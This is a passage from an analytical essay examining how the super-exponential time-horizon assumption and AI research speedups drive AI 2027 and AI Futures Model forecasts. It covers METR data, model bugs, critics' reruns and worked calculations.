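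Their other model has held up longer. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. In such a model, progress can look exponential for years because new technologies take off as older ones level off, but it stops when no new technology arrives. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The continued growth in METR's November report counts against a plateau that early but doesn't rule out a later one. Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

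Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test of eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the METR horizon, it fitted the curves to the logarithm, so any curve that bends upwards is super-exponential.

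The Epoch index, the METR horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks had all clearly accelerated. The best predictor across all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line was the best predictor.

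This slightly favours a change of slope over a smooth super-exponential. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch does not claim to have established the growth rate. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight. Each fit used only earlier data, but Epoch knew by April 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a second line.

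### Too few long tasks

The statistical comparisons matter more because METR can't measure today's best AIs precisely. The January suite still has no task longer than 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully completing only five of those 31, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. When an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

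The horizon then depends heavily on the fitted curve, and fewer failures on easy tasks can even lower it. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few of them.

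Errors in METR's estimates of task length probably make the strongest AIs' 50% horizons too long. METR found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated. One correction lowers the horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Most of the reasonable changes that METR tried lower the 50% horizons of the newest models, and several affect older models less. Measurement problems can therefore inflate the latest horizons and make growth look super-exponential. A 30% error is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent pace. An error that size could not have produced the whole speed-up since 2024, but it could easily produce or hide a slight further acceleration.

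The same caution applies to signs of a slowdown. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons seemed to return to their old slope after OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, while 50% horizons kept climbing steeply. The return to the old slope looks like the end of a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. But many of METR's alternative fits raise recent 80% horizons, in one case doubling them, so some of the gap between the two trends may come from the formula used to fit the data.

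An early verdict based on the 80% horizon also proved premature. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called GPT-5's 25-minute result strong evidence against AI 2027's super-exponential line, which projected 4 hours at the end of that year. Naam's copy of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than projected. However, the two figures come from different suites, and an exponential with a short enough doubling time could have reached 4 hours as early.

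Companies' records of their own work would avoid the limits of a fixed set of tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated success on research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The AIs did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam uses an 80% success rate instead. He puts OpenAI's horizon at that rate at only about 16 minutes and finds much slower growth than METR's trend would predict. At either success rate, a few months of data can be used to estimate how fast the horizon is growing, but not whether that growth is speeding up.

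### What would separate the curves?

Suppose the horizon is 12 hours today. It could return to doubling every seven months, double every four months, or grow super-exponentially, with the first doubling taking four months and each later one taking 10% less time than the last. The table gives the resulting horizon in hours of human work.

| Months from now | Seven-month doublings | Four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
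|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | 34 | 35 |
| 12 | 39 | 96 | 125 |
| 18 | 71 | 272 | 613 |
| 24 | 129 | 768 | about 5,000 |

A return to the old pace would be fairly easy to detect, because within ten months it would give half the time horizon that steady four-month doublings would. The super-exponential curve takes 17 months to reach double the steady curve, at about eleven working weeks compared with six. METR's confidence intervals have often spanned a factor of two in each direction, so even then a single AI's result might not distinguish the two curves. Evaluators would need to test several generations of AI on the same large set of tasks, with measured human times ranging from a week to several months.

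Shrinking doubling times would still not separate the effect of the inherent term from that of research feedback. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to measure doublings against progress instead of time. Under the five-point rule, five doublings should take 25 points on the Epoch index if growth is exponential, but only about 20 if each doubling takes 10% fewer points than the last. Effective compute would be a better measure of progress because the index's scale is open to dispute. Calculating it requires knowing how much compute went into each model and how much software efficiency had improved, and AI companies rarely publish either figure.

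## How much did the assumption move the AI 2027 forecast?

The super-exponential assumption moved the central date of the AI 2027 forecast 20 months earlier. With every other input at its median, the simpler of the scenario's two timelines models predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grows super-exponentially and in September 2028 if it grows exponentially. Those dates come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares the old model with its successor. Both dates also assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and that assumption affects the forecast just as much.

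### The time-horizon-extension model

Lifland and Jurkovic called the simpler model "time horizon extension". It calculates how long the 80% time horizon will take to reach the length a superhuman coder needs, then adjusts the answer for cost, speed and automated research. The forecasters gave a range for most inputs, and a simulation drew values from those ranges thousands of times. The figures below are Lifland's unless stated otherwise.

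The horizon starts at 15 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no allowance for measurement error, and has to reach ten working years. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month tasks from real work could probably automate large coding projects. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people who timed them were less expert and knew the code less well than an AI company's own engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required only 1.5 months, partly because METR's human testers themselves scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

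It takes 16.3 doublings to get from 15 minutes to ten working years. METR's data gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024, and another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these up and chose a median of about 4.5 months for the first doubling, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. (The simulation's median was nearer 4.7, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.)

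Each run then follows one of three growth curves. Lifland set the probabilities at 45% for exponential, 45% for super-exponential and 10% for sub-exponential, while Jurkovic set them at 50%, 40% and 10%. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last in the super-exponential runs and 10% more in the sub-exponential runs. The 10% is the same in every run, so the spread of forecast dates doesn't reflect uncertainty about how quickly doublings shrink.

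The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder. It subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better AIs internally than they have released.

All these times assume that AI progress continues at its 2024 pace. The model shortens them by assuming that AI already makes software research 1.1 times as fast, rising to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. If s is the share of the required progress completed so far, the research speedup in the original code is

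m = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s.

With software supplying half of progress and advancing at m times its 2024 pace, overall progress is (1 + m)/2 times as fast as in 2024. That multiple rises from 1.05 at the start of a run to 4.75 at the end, and the speedup cuts the total time needed to about 52% of what it would be without it.

The table shows the calculation with median inputs, counting from April 2025. The two resulting dates match those in AI Futures Project's comparison.

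| Step | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings at the 2024 pace | 77 months | 39 months |
| Add the cost and speed adjustment | 81 months | 43 months |
| Apply the AI R&D speedup | 42 months | 22 months |
| Subtract the companies' internal lead | 41 months | 21 months |
| Superhuman coder | September 2028 | January 2027 |

At the 2024 pace, the two curves are 38 months apart. The research speedup reduces the gap to 20 months because it takes more months off a long wait than a short one.

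Dropping the research speedup and keeping the super-exponential curve also gives September 2028. So with median inputs, adding either source of acceleration to a model that already has the other brings the date forward by the same amount. Without either, the date is the end of 2031 at the earliest. It would probably fall in the mid-2030s, since Lifland and Jurkovic also expected growth in compute and research staff to halve around 2028 or 2029.

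Lifland's median across all the runs was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast had a later median, 2030, because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays more often than speedups.

Lifland put more weight on a second model, "benchmarks and gaps", which had a median of December 2028. It starts from the date when AIs match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and extends the time horizon only to a few weeks. It then adds the forecasters' guesses of how long AIs will need to overcome other obstacles, such as very large codebases and work without feedback. Both models use the same probabilities for the three curves and the same kind of research speedup. The super-exponential term matters much less in the second model because the horizon doubles fewer times. The research speedup still matters a great deal. When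 titotal removed it, the median shifted later by four years.

### Why the starting horizon hardly mattered

Peter Johnson, a critic whose suggestions led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025, tested the super-exponential runs on their own with starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours. The forecast dates barely differed, even though the second horizon is about a million times as long as the first.

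With median inputs, shortening the starting time horizon from 4 hours to 15 milliseconds delays the super-exponential formula's forecast of a superhuman coder by six months, from October 2026 to April 2027. The same change delays the exponential forecast by just over four years, even before accounting for any slowdown in compute.

The first doubling takes the same time wherever the run starts, as in the Reddit user's 15-nanosecond test. A run that starts at 15 milliseconds takes 18 days to double from 4 hours, while a run that starts at 4 hours takes 4.7 months. The model therefore gives very different rates of progress for an AI with the same ability.

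The required horizon has little effect, for a similar reason. Lifland's ten-year requirement is about 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months. With Lifland's other inputs, switching between them changes the date by 16 months on the exponential curve but only four months on the super-exponential one. Both forecasters' medians fell in 2027, though they disagreed widely about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

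The length of the first doubling matters far more. The formula reaches infinity after ten times that length, so a first doubling of 2.5 to 9 months puts the singularity 25 to 90 months away, and the research speedup brings it even closer. Johnson argued that because nearly half the runs had this built-in limit, the super-exponential assumption largely determined the median. He thought the write-up should have presented such an influential assumption prominently instead of mentioning it mainly in a table.

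Lifland initially defended the model's behaviour but came to agree that it was unreasonable for very low starting horizons. He said he had chosen the 45% with current AIs in mind, and would have given rapid super-exponential growth a much lower probability if AIs could manage only milliseconds of work. He also accepted that the write-up should have made the assumption more prominent.

In the May revision, only 25% of runs are super-exponential from the start, and others can become so as the horizon grows. Lifland also added uncertainty about how much less time each doubling takes than the last. titotal calculated that about 90% of the revised runs would eventually turn super-exponential. Lifland delayed the switch in some runs because he found the case for easier doublings stronger at long horizons, but titotal saw no good reason for the delay. The revision makes the model less absurd at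 low horizons, but the probabilities of switching at each horizon are also judgements that nobody can yet check against data.

### What the critics found in the code

titotal tested the model by running it backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. With Jurkovic's median inputs, it put the AI R&D speedup in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The super-exponential curve also missed METR's past measurements badly once titotal included the research speedup. The exponential curve came closer, though titotal did not consider it a strong fit either.

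A bug caused much of the problem. Lifland meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow by a constant proportion, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then to be added to 1 to give the total multiplier. The code applied the growth to the whole multiplier instead. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the speedup should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The faulty version also takes the multiplier below 1 when run backwards, which the intended version can never do.

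Fixing this bug alone moved the model's median about nine months later. In the calculation with median inputs, the research speedup now cuts the time needed to 65% of what it would otherwise be, instead of 52%. The super-exponential date moves from January to June 2027, and the exponential date moves from September 2028 to July 2029, or later if compute growth slows that year. The gap widens from 20 months to 25, so the corrected model depends more on the shape of the curve than the published one did.

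The fix also made the super-exponential curve fit past horizons better and the exponential curve fit the earliest ones worse. Lifland and his colleagues admitted that the improvement was partly luck, since they had not run this test before publication. The better fit is weak support for the super-exponential curve, because the measurements are few and noisy, and titotal had already shown that quite different curves could fit them.

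Some of titotal's other objections were about differences between the text and the code. A chart in AI 2027 showed past horizons and a projected curve. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. However, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, had cited new AI results as fitting that curve. The team later found that the plotting code was also wrong, because it applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself.

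The team apologised for the chart but argued that it had understated their case. The model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 had lower horizons in 2025 than the chart showed, so the new results would have looked even better against that path. That may be true, but results that beat a forecast in its first few months mostly show that horizons are doubling quickly, and they provide little evidence about whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

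titotal also found that the S-shaped curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. The code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal at first accused the write-up of omitting this input, then withdrew the charge and apologised after finding it in a table. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed the forecasters' choices, and the team clarified the text. This affected only the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

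### The corrected forecast

Lifland's May 2025 revision moved the time-horizon-extension median from August 2027 to February 2029. About 13 months of that shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that further software progress takes more and more research effort. About five months came from making super-exponential growth more likely at longer horizons, instead of fixing its probability at the start. The later bug fix moved the median to November 2029.

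The corrections moved the median by 27 months in total, mostly because of changes to how the model handled automated research. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team called changes of this size normal in a young field and maintained that a flawed model was better than intuition alone. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little validation. The size of the corrections supports the more limited point that the model's original dates were much less reliable than they looked.

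### Without the super-exponential term

Lifland told titotal that someone who ruled out inherent super-exponential growth, but accepted the rest of his revised model, would still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. With that growth included, the two revised models gave roughly 25–40%. These figures predate the bug fix, which would lower them.

titotal also drew six curves that could each arguably fit METR's data if a forecaster had reasons to discount some of it. The table shows when each curve reaches Jurkovic's and Lifland's required horizons. Only the AI 2027 curve includes a research speedup.

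| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's super-exponential curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Super-exponential without a singularity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

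titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. But the table shows that "super-exponential" does not always mean "sooner". The version without a singularity reaches both horizons two years later than an exponential at the 2024–2025 pace, because it starts from a slower rate of growth. That fast exponential reaches even Lifland's ten years by mid-2029, with no help from AI research and no shrinking doublings, though the AI would then still have to become fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder. A forecaster who rejects the super-exponential term can therefore still arrive at a date before 2030, provided the faster recent pace lasts.

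### How the forecast has fared

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than the model's median even before the corrections. In August 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. AI Futures Project was evaluating its own forecast, and some of the measures were estimates. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look especially slow.

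The forecasters thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter, about coding automation, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute, but the forecasters had seen no sign of this. They thought the scenario was about right in predicting that the best Chinese models would be six months behind the leading American ones. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

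The forecasters calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The scenario has the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone, arriving in March 2027. If that date slips in the same way, counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive around October 2027 at 75% of the pace, two years before the corrected model's median.

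Stretching the scenario like this keeps its shape, including the rapid acceleration it places in late 2026 and 2027. Progress up to August 2026 could have run at 75% of the scenario's pace with or without a later acceleration, because exponential and super-exponential curves differ little early on. The mid-2027 date therefore still depends on the assumption of super-exponential growth.

The original time-horizon-extension model gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. In August 2026, its authors were still forecasting when the automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive. Lifland wrote then that his overall median of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked more accurate than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median of December 2028. He still pushes his forecasts later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than in 2025 because he considers the newer model better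 tested.

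## How much do the AI Futures Model's dates depend on it?

If the time horizon grows exponentially instead of super-exponentially, the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder moves back five years with Kokotajlo's inputs, and about a decade with inputs that are probably Lifland's. AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 models. It covers AI research in much more detail than those models, but changing the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, can still move its dates by many years.

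### How the model reaches an automated coder

The model starts from forecasts of the leading AI company's compute and human staff. It divides the compute in fixed shares among training new AIs, running experiments and running AI coders. It measures capability in effective compute.

Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped logistic curve when effective compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so the forecasters set the ceiling at 105%, which lets the share reach 100% at a finite level of effective compute. The automated coder arrives at that level. A second point on the curve comes from the forecasters' estimate of how much AI already helps. Their median estimate in December was that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers.

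In the model, human coders spend their time on the tasks where it helps most, and AIs keep getting more efficient at a task after they first become able to do it. Even a huge amount of work on one task does little to make up for neglecting another. Suppose AIs do half the tasks at negligible cost. The human coders can then spend twice as long on each of the others, and under the default settings the company's total coding labour rises 2.8-fold. But coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so the model takes the square root of that increase, and coding goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

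Research also needs compute for experiments. The model combines the two in experiment throughput, roughly the rate at which the company can carry out experiments:

X = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here L is the square root of coding labour, and α sets the weight of compute relative to labour. K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, so ten times the compute multiplies K by only 4.5. The forecasters' median for ρ is about −0.15. Because ρ is negative, even unlimited coding labour gives only a finite throughput if compute stays fixed. The forecasters are very unsure where that limit lies, and their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times.

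Multiplying throughput by research taste, which matters most after the automated coder, gives research effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β).

The difficulty exponent β (unrelated to the β in METR's success curve) sets how much harder further improvement gets as software gets better. Software efficiency S grows at a proportional rate of R/S^β, where R is research effort. If β is 0.5, a company whose software is four times as efficient gets half the percentage growth from the same research effort. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, and the cycle repeats.

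### Where the growth factor enters

None of these equations contains the time horizon. The forecasters use it only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They calculate how effective compute would grow if humans did all the research, and use the result to convert the trend in horizons by release date into a trend in horizons by effective compute. Then they extend that trend until the 80% horizon reaches the length they think an automated coder needs. In December, Lifland put that length at 125 working years and Kokotajlo at three.

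The growth factor enters at this last step. The earlier sum for shrinking doubling times gives the total effective compute required, measured in orders of magnitude instead of months. When d is below 1, that total is finite, even for reaching an infinite horizon.

The table shows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute are needed in an illustration that starts from an 80% horizon of one hour. The illustration assumes that effective compute is growing thirteenfold a year and that the horizon currently doubles every 4.5 months, so the first doubling needs about 0.42 orders of magnitude.

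| Growth factor d | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.92 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | never |
| 1.05 | 5.9 | 11.7 | never |

With exponential growth (d = 1), requiring a 125-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon multiplies the effective compute needed by about 800. At Lifland's December median of d = 0.92, the same change multiplies it by only about eight. The value of d also matters more for longer horizons. Raising it from 0.92 to 1 adds 1.5 orders of magnitude to the effective compute needed for a one-year horizon and 3.4 for a 125-year horizon.

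A lower d also raises the share of coding that AI does before the milestone. The logistic curve for that share has to pass through today's level of assistance and reach 100% at the automated coder. If the automated coder needs less effective compute, the curve rises more steeply between those points, so AI does more of the coding at each level of effective compute along the way.

### The published runs

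Several people have changed the growth factor and reported when the automated coder then arrives. The most widely quoted range comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa proposes an alternative model. Kokotajlo reported his runs in the December post.

| Run by | Other inputs | Setting changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
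| Kokotajlo | his own | none | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | his own | d = 1 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | his own | d = 1, with four-month doublings | 2030 |
| A commenter on the December post | website defaults, probably Lifland's | d = 0.99 | January 2040 |
| A commenter on the EA Forum | website defaults, probably Lifland's | d = 1 | 2042 |
| Kwa | not stated | d, over a range | 2028 to 2049 |

Kwa later said that the 2049 date came from setting d to 1, which gives plain exponential growth rather than a pessimistic extreme. Kokotajlo pointed out to him that the model also accepts values above 1, which can push the date back indefinitely. Kokotajlo reran his own exponential case in January and got 2035 instead of 2034.

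The default inputs on the model's website have changed, which makes casual runs hard to compare. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, January 2026) announced that the site would load Kokotajlo's inputs instead of Lifland's. The two commenters' runs probably predate the switch. Someone who set d to 1 after the switch would have started from Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave him a date in the mid-2030s.

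### Why the dates differ so much

The growth factor applies to every doubling between today's horizon and the required one, so its effect depends on how many doublings there are and how long the first one takes. Starting from a one-hour horizon, Kokotajlo's three-year requirement is 12.6 doublings away and Lifland's 125-year requirement is 17.9. Both forecasters assumed in December that the horizon was doubling every five and a half months.

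If the horizon were one hour at the start of 2026 and kept doubling at that pace, it would reach three years in late 2031 and 125 years in early 2034. With four-month doublings, it would reach three years in early 2030, which matches Kokotajlo's fast exponential run. The late 2031 and early 2034 dates are earlier than the model's 2034 and 2042, respectively, mainly because the model's inputs grow more slowly after this decade.

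Kwa's note approximates the AI Futures Model's compute forecast after 2030. Compute doubles each year at first, but by 2058 it grows only 25% a year. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that he assumes until 2029, a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years. It takes 3.3 years when compute doubles annually and more than ten years at 25% growth. Software improvement slows too, because research depends on compute and staff. In a run that still needs several orders of magnitude in 2030, each one therefore takes much longer than in a run that needs little more. This is why the growth factor shifts Kokotajlo's date by five years and Lifland's by about a decade.

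The slowdown matters only because the model ties the horizon to effective compute. One reader of the December post preferred to extend the METR trend as a straight line against calendar time until shortly before the automated coder. The reader argued that in other technologies, influences that speed up or slow down progress often roughly cancel out. But someone asked in reply why a moderate fall in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a collapse would break it. This objection seems reasonable, at least for a forecast that runs into the 2030s, when the slowdown in compute would be large.

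The commenter who got January 2040 also tried other ways of delaying the automated coder to the same date. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039. Raising the required horizon did not delay it that far, even at the highest value the website allowed. Combining that maximum with a d of 0.95 gave only July 2038. The singularity limits how much delay a more demanding requirement can add.

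Kokotajlo doubted that these runs were right to change one input and hold the rest fixed. He thinks the natural meaning of a horizon is the task length beyond which a company should hire a person instead of using the AI. A horizon that grows exponentially never becomes infinite, so he argues that anyone who insists on exponential growth must mean something else by "horizon". The horizon length required for an automated coder might then change as well.

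He also accepts that the change could come as a sudden jump instead of a smooth acceleration. A forecaster who doesn't know when the jump will happen should still give it a probability that rises fairly smoothly over time. A run with d set to 1 leaves out the jump, so its date is later than someone who expects a jump would give.

### What moved the forecast in April 2026

Three months after the release, both forecasters moved their median dates for the automated coder roughly a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These medians combine the model's output with the forecasters' own judgement. In December, for example, the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training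 data.

The change came from new estimates of the current doubling time and the required horizon. The forecasters switched to METR's January task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then cut his median for the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters did not list any change to the growth factor.

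A rough calculation suggests that the doubling time mattered most. With a one-hour starting horizon and d at 0.92, reaching a required horizon of three years takes as long as 8.1 doublings at the current pace. Cutting the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves about a year. Lowering the required horizon to one year then saves only another two and a half months, because it removes the last and shortest doublings. The calculation leaves out research speedups and the slowdown in inputs, but the total saving of about 15 months is close to the shift in Kokotajlo's median.

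The forecasters' other reasons included annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. They also gave some weight to AI company researchers they respected who still expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did, though they noted that many other researchers expect it later.

When a reader asked why the two forecasters still disagreed, AI Futures Project answered by changing Kokotajlo's inputs one at a time.

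| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| with doublings of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| and a required horizon of 125 years instead of one | December 2029 |
| Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

Two inputs therefore account for nearly all of the gap between their modelled dates. Lifland's doubling time is longer because he gives a little more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend. Their disagreement over the required horizon is partly about how reliable an automated coder has to be and partly about how to count the length of a task that many people do in parallel. Kokotajlo also argues that an automated coder might need only a horizon long enough to start improving quickly, because its horizon would then stay ahead of the tasks it had to do. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

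The two requirements differ by a factor of 125, but switching between them moves the date by only 14 months. That factor is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model's gap is shorter because each doubling takes less time than the last and, probably, because AI helps with research. The closeness of the two dates is therefore weak support for either of them. If d were 1, the same disagreement about the requirement would put the forecasters' dates much further apart, and the slowdown in compute would widen the gap even more.

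### A flawed measure or honest uncertainty?

Kwa considers this sensitivity a flaw. He argues in his METR note that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the growth factor precisely, and that direct measures of how much AI helps would give much narrower ranges. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and he thinks such complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

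In an earlier note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa from METR (2026) says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's usual feedback, because none of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. He also says there is little data on how strongly super-exponential the horizon's growth will be.

The automated coder milestone is vague too. In April, the forecasters described it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company faces this choice, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

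Others think the evidence supports a wide range. One reader told Kwa that a good model should capture reality, which seems highly uncertain here, and worried that precise models make people overconfident. Removing an uncertain input makes a forecast more precise, but more accurate only if something better replaces it. The AI Futures Model's results do at least reflect its uncertainty. With Lifland's December inputs, it gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2062, and he moved that date to 2085 in his overall forecast.

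Both sides have a point, because the range from 2028 to 2049 mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows how much more effective compute an automated coder needs, and a forecast should reflect that. But the growth factor d and the required horizon also depend on how someone counts long tasks done by many people. Adding up everyone's time may lengthen the required horizon and may also make doublings get easier faster. These two changes could cancel out, leaving the required effective compute unchanged. If d varies while the required horizon stays fixed, a disagreement about units can shift the forecast by many years.

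The useful comparison is therefore between estimates of the effective compute required, however forecasters arrive at them. In the illustration above, the plausible settings range from about 3 to 7.5 orders of magnitude. The time horizon is one way to choose a number in that range. The forecasters agree that there are other ways, such as estimates based on the human brain, and said they would have liked to include some but ran out of time before the launch.

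Kwa thinks current evidence already counts against the late end. He assumed that AI did at most 20% of the work of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, based on an uplift of 1.6 that the model's website displayed at the time. Extending the logistic curve through those two points, he calculated that AI would do 95% of the work before about 2045 and by the time that horizons reached 14 years, well short of Lifland's 125. Lifland later said the website should have shown 1.8, which would make the curve steeper and the date earlier.

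But this calculation also relies on an uncertain curve. Neither starting figure was measured, and small errors in them change the slope a great deal. If AI did 30% of the work at the start of 2025, for example, the curve would rise only about 40% as fast. Lifland replied that he doubts uplift gives much tighter ranges than the time horizon does, because there is so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. He and Kwa later agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026 if someone collected the data.

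## How does the assumption combine with AI speeding up AI research?

The super-exponential term reduces the progress needed for each doubling of the time horizon, while the AI R&D speedup makes that progress faster. If a doubling requires 10% less progress than the previous one, and progress is now 10% faster, it takes 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, as long as the previous one. Because the two effects multiply, each saves less time when the other has already shortened the doubling.

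### Sixteen doublings with faster research

In the earlier illustration, the horizon started at 3 hours, the first doubling took four months, and the milestone was sixteen doublings away. Suppose that AI also raises the pace of progress gradually towards twice its starting level. Number the doublings from 0 to 15, and let doubling k run at 2^(k/16) times the starting pace. The first doubling gets no help, the ninth runs 1.41 times as fast, and the last runs 1.92 times as fast. Doubling k then takes

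4 × d^k × 2^(−k/16) months,

where d is 1 on the exponential curve and 0.9 on the super-exponential one. The table adds up all sixteen doublings and repeats the sum for stronger speedups. The speeds are illustrative and come from no published model.

| Months to the milestone | No speedup | Pace rises towards 2× | towards 4× | towards 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (d = 1) | 64 | 47.2 | 36.1 | 28.7 |
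| Super-exponential (d = 0.9) | 32.6 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 18.6 |

A research speedup that rises towards 2× saves about 17 months on the exponential curve but only about 6 on the super-exponential one. It helps most with the late doublings, which are already short on the super-exponential curve. Without the speedup, the last eight doublings take 32 months on the exponential curve and fewer than 10 on the super-exponential one.

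A larger AI speedup narrows the gap between the exponential and super-exponential curves, from 31 months with no speedup to 10 months with a pace that rises towards 8×. So the more help a forecaster expects from AI, the less the super-exponential assumption changes the forecast date. If the pace rose towards 5.4×, the exponential curve would take 32.6 months, the same as the super-exponential curve with no speedup. The overall pace in the AI 2027 model rose to 4.75 times its 2024 level, which is why, with median inputs, removing the speedup delayed the superhuman coder by about as much as removing the super-exponential term.

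These multiples apply to all AI progress, including progress from compute. If software supplies half of progress and compute growth doesn't change, software research must go three times as fast to double the overall pace and 15 times as fast to multiply it by eight.

The timing of the speedup matters too. In the table, the speedup depends on the AI's horizon, so an AI with a given horizon helps equally on either curve. In the AI 2027 code, it depends on the share of the required progress already completed. On the super-exponential curve, half of that progress is complete after five of the sixteen doublings, so AI begins to help substantially at much shorter horizons. This gives the curve an extra advantage unrelated to how easy the doublings are. Under this rule, a pace rising towards 2× would cut both waits by about 28%, to 46 months on the exponential curve and 23.5 months on the super-exponential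 one.

### When research feedback sustains itself

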